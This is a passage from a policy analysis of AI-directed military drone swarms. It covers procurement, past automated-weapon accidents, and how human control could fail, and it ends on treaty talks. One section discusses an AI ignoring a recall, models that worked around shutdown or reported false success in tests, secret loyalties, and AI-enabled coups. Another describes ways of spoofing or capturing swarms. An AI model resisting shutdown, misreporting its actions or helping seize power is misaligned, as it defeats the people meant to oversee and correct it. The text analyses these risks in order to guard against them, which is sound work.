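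In May, Shield AI (2026) announced that the Pentagon had selected its Hivemind software to let groups of LUCAS drones coordinate and adapt while humans kept control of strike decisions. The company planned a demonstration that autumn with a single operator. HuffPost Greece reports that the operator would control a leader drone and the others would follow it. This arrangement is simple to command, but an enemy who deceived the leader drone could mislead the whole group. Defense Daily's *Shield AI's AI Pilot Software Selected To Provide Collaborative Autonomy* quotes a Pentagon official who was more cautious than the company, saying the department had taken an "initial step" to integrate and assess the software.

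Shield AI's president, Brandon Tseng, says that its AI pilots raised the hit rate of attack drones in Ukraine from 10% to 100%. Tseng did not give the number of flights or the conditions, and his claim is about hitting targets, not about drones coordinating. But an army could have good reason to buy the software even if the true improvement were tiny. One of these drones costs $8,000, including about $1,000 for the AI pilot. Without the AI pilot, a drone costs about $7,000, so at a 10% hit rate each hit costs about $70,000. The software would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate to 11.5%.

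Most of the small drones the Pentagon has on order are not swarm weapons. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reported a plan to buy about 60,000 drones from companies in the competition's second round. Of these, 14,000 would come from the winner, Neros, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (2026). Neros's drone has last-mile autonomy, meaning it can fly itself to a target that an operator has selected, even without a radio link.

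Large stocks of such drones could still become swarms. The Pentagon is already trying this with LUCAS, and a video from January 2026 showed small drones using swarming software from the American company Auterion. The operator picks a target, and if one drone is lost, another takes over its task. An army whose drones have suitable radios and computers could therefore turn them into a swarm with a software update, which outsiders would find much harder to notice than a new factory.

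### Britain's eight drones

Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, tested two competing swarm systems and gave the Army eight drones for further experiments. By September 2026 soldiers had completed eight weeks of trials. The Ukrainian news site Komentari, citing The Telegraph, reported that in an earlier test in Wales two quadcopters scouted while others tracked a mock armoured column, and a person approved the simulated strike.

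Earlier demonstrations used more than eight drones. Janes describes a British one in which three operators managed 20, and in 2016 American jets released 103 small Perdix drones that flew in formation over a test area. The newer trials are probably better evidence of military usefulness, because soldiers used the drones for representative battlefield tasks.

Troops from Britain, the United States and Australia also flew up to six drones at a time on Salisbury Plain in June, Mediafax reported. According to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), the three countries linked their swarms through national servers and worked on sharing the images that train their recognition software. More images should improve accuracy, but if a batch of wrongly labelled vehicles entered the shared training data, all three armies' software could make the same mistakes.

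For 2027 the organisers plan to add simulated drones to reach the size of swarm that an army might use in combat.

### Why the field evidence is thin

Almost all public information about these weapons comes from the armies that use them, their enemies or the companies that sell them. Israel released only part of its account of Gaza. Lockheed Martin says a defensive swarm it demonstrated in September 2026 kept its formation when some drones temporarily lost their connection, but a single demonstration by the maker cannot show how often the swarm would hold formation against real jamming.

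Even 100 Swarmer missions without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%, and only for groups of three to eight drones.

In March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones over a narrow front. This is the largest possible case of swarm use and one of the least certain. The Straits Times says swarms may have played a role, but hundreds of drones flown by separate pilots could have looked much the same.

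None of these machines is close to microscopic. Neros's winning drone is a 10-inch model, roughly 750 times as long as the Penn and Michigan robot. Combat experience with drones of this size is useful evidence about command and coordination, but not about whether tiny machines could do harm.

### The orchestrator contest

No army is known to have put a general AI in charge of a swarm. The closest step is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a Pentagon contest for software that would turn a commander's voice, text or touch input into actions by a mixed fleet of drones, boats and ground vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit announced the contest on 13 January, with up to $100 million in awards, in *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026).

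The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes a six-month contest in five phases, from writing software to real-world tests. The later phases include finding targets and eventually attacking them. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose autonomous warfare group helped launch the contest, wanted commanders to state effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language. He also said that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why.

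The AI companies disagreed about how much of the project to take on. OpenAI joined through defence companies that the Pentagon had selected, including Applied Intuition, which also led one of the British swarm teams. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites people who said that OpenAI's technology would only translate a commander's words into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working together on the entire project, although Musk had signed a 2015 open letter warning about autonomous weapons.

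Several defence officials worried about putting generative AI into weapons and wanted to confine it to translation, as OpenAI did. This limit is sensible, but translating an order can involve important decisions. If a commander says "stop anything crossing that bridge", the model must decide whether "stop" means watch, block or attack, and what counts as "anything". Models in the simulated drone missions sometimes misapplied much clearer rules. The limit would work best if the model had to show the commander its interpretation before the machines acted.

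Google was among the successful applicants but withdrew on 11 February. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg (*Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026).

Anthropic also bid, unsuccessfully. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that the company applied during tense negotiations with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use them for domestic surveillance or to control autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight. The Pentagon refused, and in late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from doing business with Anthropic. The bid suggests that Anthropic thought some ways of commanding a swarm were compatible with its limits.

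The contest continued without either company. A firm that refuses such work can keep its own model out of a weapon, but the customer can still turn to a competitor.

On 19 November the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). It promised to publish the results when the contest ends. The contest was still running, so the planned six months had become at least ten. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators tested the entries live and assessed whether they reduced the operator's workload and worked with different vehicles. An entry could do well on both counts and still misinterpret an unusual order, and the Pentagon has not published how often any did.

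### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon also wants a permanent organisation to run its drones. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners aim to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin initial operations by 1 October.

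A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. The planners wrote that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation, so at least some of the work could go ahead without it. Max Strasiser, the chief operating officer of the project to set up the command, also spoke for the Pentagon about the orchestrator, which suggests that planners see the command and the orchestrator as parts of one effort.

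The command's approved mission is to help industry and the armed forces build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. That does not put an AI in command, but it would give one organisation a strong incentive to connect many kinds of machine to the same control software. Any common-mode failure would then affect more machines.

### Accidents with automated systems

The best-documented failures are much older than today's AI models. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The system's criteria for such missiles were too broad, the jet's identification signal was not working, and the battery lacked the communications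 that would have given it a wider view of the air traffic. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a war with some 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. With that many chances, even a very unlikely error could happen. A swarm would have the same problem. If each of 10,000 machines examined 100 objects, an error rate of one in 100,000 would still produce about ten mistakes.

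People still dispute AI's part in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help find targets, had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

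Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many people can review targets at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school. But if the intelligence was out of date, a person approving the target from the same records could easily have repeated the error. The strike did not involve a swarm, and no public evidence shows that an AI chose the school.

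Waymo's driverless cars are a civilian example of how machines with the same software can make the same mistake. In November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's statement that nobody was hurt and its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Even a fleet that is safer than people on average can have several cars make the same mistake in an unusual place.

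Waymo responded by pausing driverless freeway rides across the country. It could do this because it runs the whole fleet, and its cars can stay off freeways without stranding passengers or losing contact with the company. A commander whose armed swarm is being jammed might have no way to order it to pause.

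## How control and oversight would fail

People can lose control of a swarm through jamming, but also while every radio works, because nobody notices the problem or because the machines are doing exactly what somebody told them to. A recall succeeds only if someone notices the problem in time, decides to act and sends the order, and if the machines then receive it, obey it and have a safe way to stop. The table lists eight failures that interrupt this sequence at different points.

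| Failure | What the overseer would probably see | Could a recall still work? | Evidence that it can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI misreads the order | Normal progress on the wrong task | Yes, if someone notices in time | Good, from simulations |
| Machines lose contact | Old or missing positions | Only when contact returns | Good, from field exercises and a weapons test |
| All machines share a fault | Normal reports, or many alarms at once | Yes, unless the fault affects the command link | Strong for other machines, thin for swarms |
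| An enemy deceives or captures machines | Reports that look normal or slightly odd | Only for machines that still accept genuine orders | Strong for single drones, laboratory tests for swarms |
| Approval becomes a reflex | A stream of plausible requests | Yes, but people may not think to use it | Good, from automated air defence |
| The directing AI ignores a recall | Perhaps a message that it has stopped | Only through a channel the AI doesn't control | Mostly argument |
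| A few people seize power | Perhaps nothing until they act | Yes, but only they can order it | Argument and the history of coups |
| Two swarms escalate | What looks like an enemy attack | Each side can recall only its own | Argument and similar events in markets |

### A misread order

If the directing AI misunderstands the commander's goal, every later step can still go perfectly. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagine a system told to reduce enemy activity, which measures its success by how little gunfire it detects. It starts attacking building sites and fireworks because they are loud. The overseer would see the measure improving.

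That example is invented, but something similar happened on a small scale in the simulated drone missions. Language models had the right readings and a one-line rule, but still made the wrong decision about irrigation.

One safeguard is to restrict what the AI can order. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) describes four ways to steer a swarm. Operators can switch between packaged behaviours, change settings such as the spacing between machines, control a few chosen members, or place virtual beacons that attract or repel the others. With most of these methods, the operator changes something that individual machines respond to and relies on the resulting group behaviour. Verbruggen expected packaged behaviours, or "playbooks", to be the most common method in battle. They are less likely to be misread, but they reflect what the designers intended months or years earlier, which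 may not be what the commander wants now.

The machine could also request human input when it is unsure. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) reports that the Pentagon's 2012 policy required a weapon to seek further input or break off if it could not carry out an attack as its operator intended. This helps when the software can detect the mismatch, but a system that has misread the order usually won't, because it compares its actions with its own reading.

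An overseer who sees a swarm behave correctly may not know whether it will keep doing so. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) treats predictability (an AI does what people expect) and understandability (people can follow its reasons) as separate requirements. An operator might know from experience that a swarm always avoids a particular road, but not know why. If the swarm avoids the road because of parked lorries and not because of the school beside it, it may stop avoiding the road when the lorries leave.

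### Machines that lose contact

Many designers expect radio links to break and program the machine to continue alone when they do. Wood and colleagues describe this kind of autonomy as a fail-safe for completing the mission, but it also means that a machine may keep looking for targets after its overseer can no longer reach it.

The alternatives are risky too. A drone that flies home may lead the enemy to its launch site, one that lands may be captured, and one that hovers will eventually run out of power and fall on whatever is below. An army under pressure therefore has reasons to choose "continue" as the default.

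Weapons can also revert to a default when nobody has jammed them. *Drone swarms* (Verbruggen, 2021) describes a December 2020 test of the US military's Golden Horde programme in which two weapons with coordinating software bombed the wrong target. The Air Force said a software-loading error had kept the new target positions from reaching the navigation systems, so the weapons went to their default positions. This is direct evidence of the failure in real weapons, though only two were involved.

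*Robotic Swarms* (2020), a brief from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that controlling each member of a large swarm would be counterproductive and most likely impossible, so people must command the swarm as a whole. A recall would then be an order broadcast to every machine. If each broadcast had an independent 90% chance of reaching each of 10,000 machines, about 10 would still not have received the order after three broadcasts. But if a hill blocked the signal to 200 machines, all 200 would remain active however many times the order was repeated.

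Verbruggen (2019) warns that repeated orders to regroup can break up a scattered swarm further. She also cites researchers who doubt that people could always abort a mission once a swarm with emergent behaviour starts acting dangerously. Those doubts come mainly from laboratory robotics, but the commander at Fort Campbell faced a simpler version of the problem when drones were falling and it took minutes before they could be recalled.

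Time and area limits work without a radio link, so they are probably the most useful safeguards here. However, an area limit works only if the machine can determine its position, and an enemy who jams its radio will often jam satellite navigation as well. A timer still works under jamming, but a drone with 20 minutes left and a speed of 10 metres per second can travel another 12 kilometres.

A stricter version lets a machine attack only if it has received a fresh signal within, say, the past two minutes, so any machine that loses contact soon disarms itself. This also lets an enemy with a good jammer disarm the whole swarm, so armies may refuse to use this rule in the wars where contact is most likely to fail.

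### An invented example

In an invented case, an officer uses 300 small armed drones to protect a supply convoy during a 40-minute drive through empty country. The order is to keep unknown vehicles away from the convoy until it arrives. The directing AI turns this into a rule that the drones must follow a radio beacon on the first truck and stop any unknown vehicle that comes within 500 metres, by force if it ignores a warning. The officer reads and approves the rule. The drones may not leave the 500-metre circle, and a timer will disarm them after an hour.

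After 25 minutes the drivers find the road blocked and turn off through a town. The circle moves with the beacon, so it now covers streets full of ordinary cars. Everything looks normal on the officer's display because every drone is inside its permitted area.

A minute later the officer notices that the number of unknown vehicles is rising fast and sends a recall. Of the 300 drones, 270 confirm it. The display lists the other 30 as out of contact. Of those, 18 have crashed or landed, and 12 are behind buildings and still following the last order. The officer can't tell which are which. The timer has 34 minutes left, and soon one of the 12 attacks a delivery van whose driver did not recognise the warning.

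No equipment malfunctioned. The order made sense on an empty road, the AI interpreted it reasonably, and the drones stayed within their area limit. A limit fixed to the map would have kept the drones out of the town, but the convoy would have lost its protection as soon as it left the planned road. Permission that expired after two minutes would have disarmed the 12 drones much sooner, but it would also have disarmed any drone that spent two minutes behind a hill earlier in the journey.

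### One fault in every machine

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed. Many could not stay running long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. The case did not involve weapons, but it shows how a fault shared by many machines can also break the channel people need to correct it.

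In a swarm, the fault might instead leave the radios working but affect how the machines recognise objects. The overseer could then still recall them, but might see no reason to, because the program that misidentifies the objects also writes the reports.

Data are a likely source of such faults. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) lists the quality, availability and bias of data among the technical problems that could make military AI unpredictable. UNIDIR's *Publications on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Military Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes failures that are certain to happen sometimes but that nobody can anticipate individually. Colijn and Podar give the ordinary example of software that becomes less accurate when uniforms change during a long war, because it was trained on the old ones.

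Wood and colleagues looked at a South Korean anti-tank missile whose maker advertised training on more than 800,000 images. That many images would make only about nine hours of film at 24 frames a second, although carefully chosen stills can contain much more variety than continuous film of that length. Every missile with that software shares any gaps the images left.

Staged release is a good defence against faults that appear immediately. If the operator launches 100 machines out of 10,000 and waits, a fault that affects all of them will probably show in the first 100. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after its failure. The method cannot catch a fault that appears only in fog, on a certain date or when an enemy creates the right conditions. In combat, launching 100 machines first would also warn the enemy that more were coming.

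### Deception and capture

An enemy can deceive the machines with decoys or false signals, or take some of them over. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes recognition software that identifies cardboard cut-outs of wheels as an enemy truck with 95% confidence. That figure measures how well the image fits what the software has learned, but an overseer could easily mistake it for the chance that a truck is there.

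In 2012, researchers from the University of Texas used fake GPS signals to make a small unmanned helicopter descend. There is less evidence that whole swarms can be misdirected, but mathematically, if robots steer by averaging their neighbors' courses, even one robot that keeps a fixed course can gradually turn many others.

How much an enemy gains by capturing one machine depends on how the swarm distributes its orders. Verbruggen notes that swarms with a central planner are easier to predict but vulnerable to the loss of their leader. An enemy who captured the leader might therefore gain control of the whole swarm. In a decentralised swarm, a captured machine influences only those around it, at least initially. But the swarm's behaviour may then change so gradually that the overseer mistakes the change for normal variation.

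An enemy could also forge a recall. Digital signatures largely prevent this, though they don't help if a genuine recall never reaches the machine. Each machine needs only the key that checks signatures, so capturing a machine doesn't reveal the secret key that creates them. The order must also include a time or serial number, or the enemy could record a genuine order and send it again later.

Machines can pass orders along, but their designers must decide how many neighbours have to send the same order before a machine obeys it. If orders are unsigned and one neighbour is enough, one captured machine can stop or misdirect the rest. If three are required, a group of three machines that has drifted away can never be recalled, because each has only two neighbours.

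A sensible compromise is to make the swarm accept stop orders much more readily than attack orders, because a false attack order can make it attack anyone. A false stop order can still ruin a mission, and may lead to the deaths of soldiers who depend on it.

### Approval as a reflex

Suppose 1,000 machines each send one request an hour for permission to attack. A request arrives every 3.6 seconds on average. If a person spends one minute on each, the army needs at least 17 people working without a break. With fewer people, it must either delay the attacks or give each request less time.

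In a statement quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, the American delegation to UN talks on autonomous weapons said that an operator might control every part of a weapon but exercise little judgement if they were "only reflexively pressing a button". The United States was arguing against defining human control too narrowly, but the remark applies equally to its own weapons. A person was in charge of the Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003, but the crew had only about a minute to decide.

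The defence analyst Paul Scharre expects pressure for speed to push people out of decisions altogether, though in an October 2025 interview with Rodriguez he said he thought this would take decades. But people can stop exercising judgement long before anyone removes them. The Iran campaign's rate of more than 1,000 targets in a day makes that problem look much closer than decades away.

A recall would work technically, but people who have approved hundreds of correct requests may not recognise the request that should make them order a recall. Verbruggen adds that someone who only supervises a system can get bored and lose concentration, and needs time to work out what is happening when an emergency begins.

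Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fake images of weapons into baggage scans and recording whether screeners notice them. Armies could insert false requests in the same way, provided the system could never carry them out. This would measure inattention, but only to the kinds of mistake the testers had thought to imitate.

Another answer is to make more decisions in advance, as van Diggelen and colleagues recommend. According to Verbruggen, commanders on American warships with the Aegis defence system already set rules for each mission in advance, and someone must insert a physical key before the ship can fire a missile.

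Devitt proposes doing the same more thoroughly, through an "advance control directive". The commander and a team of legal and technical experts would rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down fast decisions and speeding up slow ones. The commander would then sign a document setting out the permitted missions, acceptable risks, operating conditions, safety procedures and who is responsible for what. The machines would act only within the document's limits and keep records for later review.

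The idea comes from medicine, where patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. Devitt admits there is much evidence that such directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Illness develops in ways that patients and doctors did not discuss, and war is probably even less predictable. Devitt replies that designers can limit a machine to a few well-understood functions, and that the machine won't revise the agreement. That is reassuring when the directive is right, but if events have made it wrong, a machine that follows it will do the wrong thing. A directing AI that can rewrite its plans may also lead the machines into situations the directive never covered.

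### An AI that ignores a recall

All the failures described so far could happen even to an AI that would obey any recall it received and understood. The stop-button argument concerns an AI that understands the order and disobeys it. Colijn and Podar imagine a unit with orders to "defend at all costs". Its commanders recall it when tension falls, but the system treats the recall as contrary to its objective and stays.

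A system could ignore a recall order without hating people or fearing death. Suppose it chooses whatever gives the highest expected score, and it receives 100 points for completing its mission and none for obeying a recall. If it estimates an 80% chance of success, continuing has an expected score of 80 points, so it continues.

The right reward for obeying a recall order is hard to set. Suppose the system expects 80 points from continuing its mission. With a reward of 50 points for obeying, it still prefers to continue. With 90, it prefers to be recalled, so it has a reason to provoke a recall, perhaps by alarming its operators. A reward of exactly 80 makes it indifferent. Nate Soares and colleagues studied this approach in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found that an indifferent system has no reason to keep its stop mechanism working or to build one into other machines it designs.

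Uncertainty about what the commander wants offers a better approach, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose an AI estimates a 70% chance that continuing is worth 10 points to the commander and a 30% chance that it costs 20. Continuing regardless has an expected value of

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If the commander knows which case is true and will stop the AI in the bad one, leaving the choice to the commander is worth

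0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The AI then does better by accepting the recall. This advantage disappears if the AI is certain that it understands the goal. It shrinks if the AI expects the commander to make mistakes, as a commander whose information is half a minute old may well do.

Colijn and Podar state as a general rule that AI resists shutdown, but their invented scenario can't support such a broad claim. Today's language models don't choose every action by maximising one fixed score, and developers train them to accept instructions to stop. Some models have still worked around attempts to stop them in laboratory tests, so the possibility is worth taking seriously, but nobody can tell from those tests how often an AI controlling a weapon would do the same.

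The overseer might not be able to tell refusal from error. In the tests with single drones, language models often reported success after failing, with no sign that they were resisting. A message that the swarm has stopped is therefore weak evidence that it has, whether the AI would be refusing or mistaken.

The obvious safeguard is a separate stop channel, with a receiver on each machine that takes orders directly from people and disables the weapon regardless of the AI's commands. This should work whether the AI makes a mistake or refuses to stop. But the receiver needs a signal, and the AI may send the machines out of range for ordinary tactical reasons. Disarming the machines also leaves the AI running and in command of any other systems it controls.

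### Control in too few hands

A swarm that obeys every order and recall command can still be out of society's control if the people commanding it use it to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the non-profit research group Forethought, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, as long as other forces stayed out of the way. Even a few battalions contain hundreds of people who can refuse, hesitate or warn somebody, and replacing them with machines removes that obstacle.

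A Forethought report describes four ways to seize power with military AI. A leader could have the machines built to put the leader's orders above the law. A developer could build a secret loyalty into them. An attacker could hack them, or a small group could build its own force in secret. In one of the report's invented scenarios, the head of an AI company orders a robot workforce to make an army of tiny drones, which disable key officials and patrol the capital.

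In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a larger version, with millions or billions of armed drones under local AI control and a more powerful AI coordinating them worldwide. He fears that there would be too few "fingers on the button". Amodei still wants part of this technology to go ahead. He runs a company that sells AI to governments, and he supports arming democracies with it.

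Outsiders might see only a normal chain of command until the machines acted. The evidence is historical and theoretical. Past coups show that people will try to seize power and that a small force can be enough, but no one has used an autonomous army to do it. Forethought says its scenarios require AI much more capable than the models of 2025, and that most of the scenarios also require the armed forces to have adopted it widely.

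It recommends that several officials share control, that armies use AI from more than one developer, that independent auditors look for secret loyalties, and that military AI refuse illegal orders. Each measure helps, but has limits. If three of five officials must approve an attack, a plotter among them needs two accomplices, which is harder than acting alone but far easier than winning over an army. Using several developers offers less protection if they copy one another's software. And a leader who already controls the government may be able to change the laws the AI is supposed to follow.

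Shared control can also delay recall. If three people must agree to stop a swarm, it may stop too late. Designers could require three people to start an attack and only one to end it. But someone plotting a coup could then use the stop order alone to disable the forces that would have resisted.

### Two swarms that react to each other

Suppose a scouting swarm drifts towards a border. The other country's system launches drones to watch it, the first system classifies this as preparation for an attack and sends more drones, and each system keeps responding to the other according to its rules. Verbruggen points out that operators already struggle to understand their own swarm, so an opponent will find it even harder to understand and may not be able to tell whether the swarm is armed. *The more than human biopolitics of swarming* also warns that interactions between swarms make unpredictable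 events and escalation more likely.

No public record describes two AI-directed swarms meeting in combat, but simpler programs have escalated against each other. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers used software to price the same out-of-print biology book. One program slightly undercut the other seller, at 0.9983 times their price, while the other program set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each full round multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and the price of one copy reached nearly $24 million before anyone corrected it.

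The same arithmetic applies to drones. If side A launches a drones for each one it sees from side B, and B launches b for each one it sees from A, the numbers grow whenever

a × b > 1

If side A sends 1.3 drones for each one it sees (a = 1.3) and side B sends 0.9 (b = 0.9), each round multiplies the force by 1.17. If A starts with 10 drones and each round takes a minute, it would have about 1,000 in the air after half an hour, even though B always sends fewer than it sees.

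Each government can recall only its own swarm, and may think it too dangerous to do so alone. Limiting how many machines can launch without a person's decision would slow the escalation, but a government that fears a sudden attack will be tempted to set the limit high. Stock exchanges can interrupt similar spirals by pausing trading, because they have authority over both sides. A five-second halt in futures trading helped to stop the "flash crash" of May 2010. Two hostile armies would have to agree on a pause in advance and trust each other to observe it.

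### When the machines are very small

Outside a laboratory, microrobots like the one from Penn and Michigan could not confirm a recall the way 270 of the officer's drones did in the invented example. No one could collect them all either. Even if a clean-up team recovered 99.9% of a million robots, 1,000 would remain.

Investigators would also struggle to find out who had released the microrobots. A missile leaves a track on radar, but a container of microrobots might not, and the person who opened it could be far away before anyone noticed. Investigators might identify where the chips were made, because few factories can make them, but that would not show who obtained the robots afterwards. Manufacturers could add identifying marks, as Swiss law requires for explosives, but a government planning a secret attack would leave them out. Because of this uncertainty, the victim could blame the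 wrong state and start an escalation between the two.

Small size also removes some dangers. A robot that can store only 32 instructions cannot reinterpret a recall order or invent a new plan, so any such misjudgement must come from the directing AI or from people. Short range and tiny energy supplies limit the harm such robots can do, whatever the AI orders.

Because there is so little control after release, nearly every important decision comes before it. Staged release and advance directives therefore matter more than stop channels, and an error in either is much harder to correct.

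Even built-in time limits would be less reliable in machines that copy themselves. A copying error could disable the timer, and the faulty machine would outlive the others and keep making copies. If one machine in a billion had a broken timer, a tonne of machines the size of bacteria would contain about a billion that never switched off. Freitas's broadcast architecture, in which machines copy themselves only on outside instructions, would avoid much of this problem.

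## Rules that apply now

No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and none mentions swarms or machines too small to see. More general rules apply, but they have gaps.

| Rule | Status, December 2026 | A swarm | A machine too small to see | A general AI in command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | In force | Yes | Yes | Only through the people and state that use it |
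| Biological and chemical weapons conventions | In force | If it delivers a banned substance | If it delivers a banned substance, or is one | Yes, whoever gives the order |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | In force | Yes, except unarmed members | If it is a weapon | Unclear |
| US Senate committee's rules | Not law | Yes | Yes, but it could hardly comply | Probably |
| New Geneva instrument | Not yet written | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

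### What existing law forbids

Under the law of armed conflict, attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect, and take feasible precautions. These duties apply to weapons of any size. Releasing a cloud of microrobots to drift on the wind would probably be illegal, because nobody could aim it at a military target.

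The laws of war place duties on people and states, so a general AI cannot itself commit a war crime. If an officer gave it a broad goal and it chose an unlawful target, prosecutors might find nobody who had intended that attack. The state would still be responsible for what its armed forces did.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bind nearly every country. They ban biological agents, toxins and toxic chemicals except for purposes such as medicine and protection, as well as equipment of any size designed to deliver them as weapons. States must also stop anyone on their territory from making such weapons, so a government could hardly excuse itself by blaming an AI.

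Machines that do harm by force, heat or explosives fall outside both conventions. This boundary is less clear at the nanoscale. A machine built from DNA or proteins would probably count as a biological agent, since the biological convention's members have agreed that it covers artificial agents. A self-copying machine made of diamond might count as neither biological nor toxic.

### The Geneva talks

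The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a new rule. Before the November 2026 review conference, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement about autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to the Afghan news agency Khaama Press, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

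*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker over the week. Supporters began the week planning to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By two o'clock on the last night, they were offering to negotiate an "instrument" of unspecified legal force, provided that it included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly rejected both the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

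A group of government experts now has two years to do this and to recommend whether the result should be binding. Anews reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Løvold, who favours a treaty, stresses that Russia and the United States can each still veto one. The convention's members last adopted a new protocol in 2003, which supports Løvold's caution.

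Supporters argued that these weapons raise new problems and that technology is moving faster than diplomacy. Some opponents replied that existing humanitarian law is enough, a position Russia has held for years. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes another objection from American officials, who argue that the United States may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do.

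The split over a new protocol does not follow military alliances. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of Guardian reporting, lists China, Iran and Ukraine among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one, and names Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement.

China has defined the weapons very narrowly, so its openness means less than it seems to. In a 2018 paper for the talks, it listed five features: the weapon is lethal, works without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that go beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five, a swarm that can be ordered back falls outside the definition, even if jamming would block the order in battle.

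The definition Russia proposed in 2019 has a different gap because it leaves out ordnance, meaning munitions such as bombs and missiles. Russia could argue that the V2U, which destroys itself when it attacks, is a munition and therefore exempt.

Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as happened with the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The Red Cross says 163 states, more than belong to the convention, backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty, and a swarm treaty without them would leave out most of the states best able to build swarms.

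### What the Red Cross test would require

The Red Cross wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. Under its 2021 position, people must be able to understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects. A swarm that defended a ship against incoming drones, far from other vessels, might be allowed.

A swarm over a town would need much stronger evidence. Showing with 95% confidence that serious unintended attacks happen in fewer than one mission in 1,000 takes about 3,000 missions without such an attack. With 1,000 drones per mission, that means three million drone flights. Armies would run most of these missions in simulation, but in a cloakroom trial, simulation made even five robots look safer than they were.

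The evidence could also become outdated if the weapon kept learning after its tests. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out that an enemy could manipulate what the weapon learned from. A new version of the directing AI would also make old test results less reliable. A general AI free to invent its own plans would probably fail the Red Cross test today.

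### The Pentagon's directive

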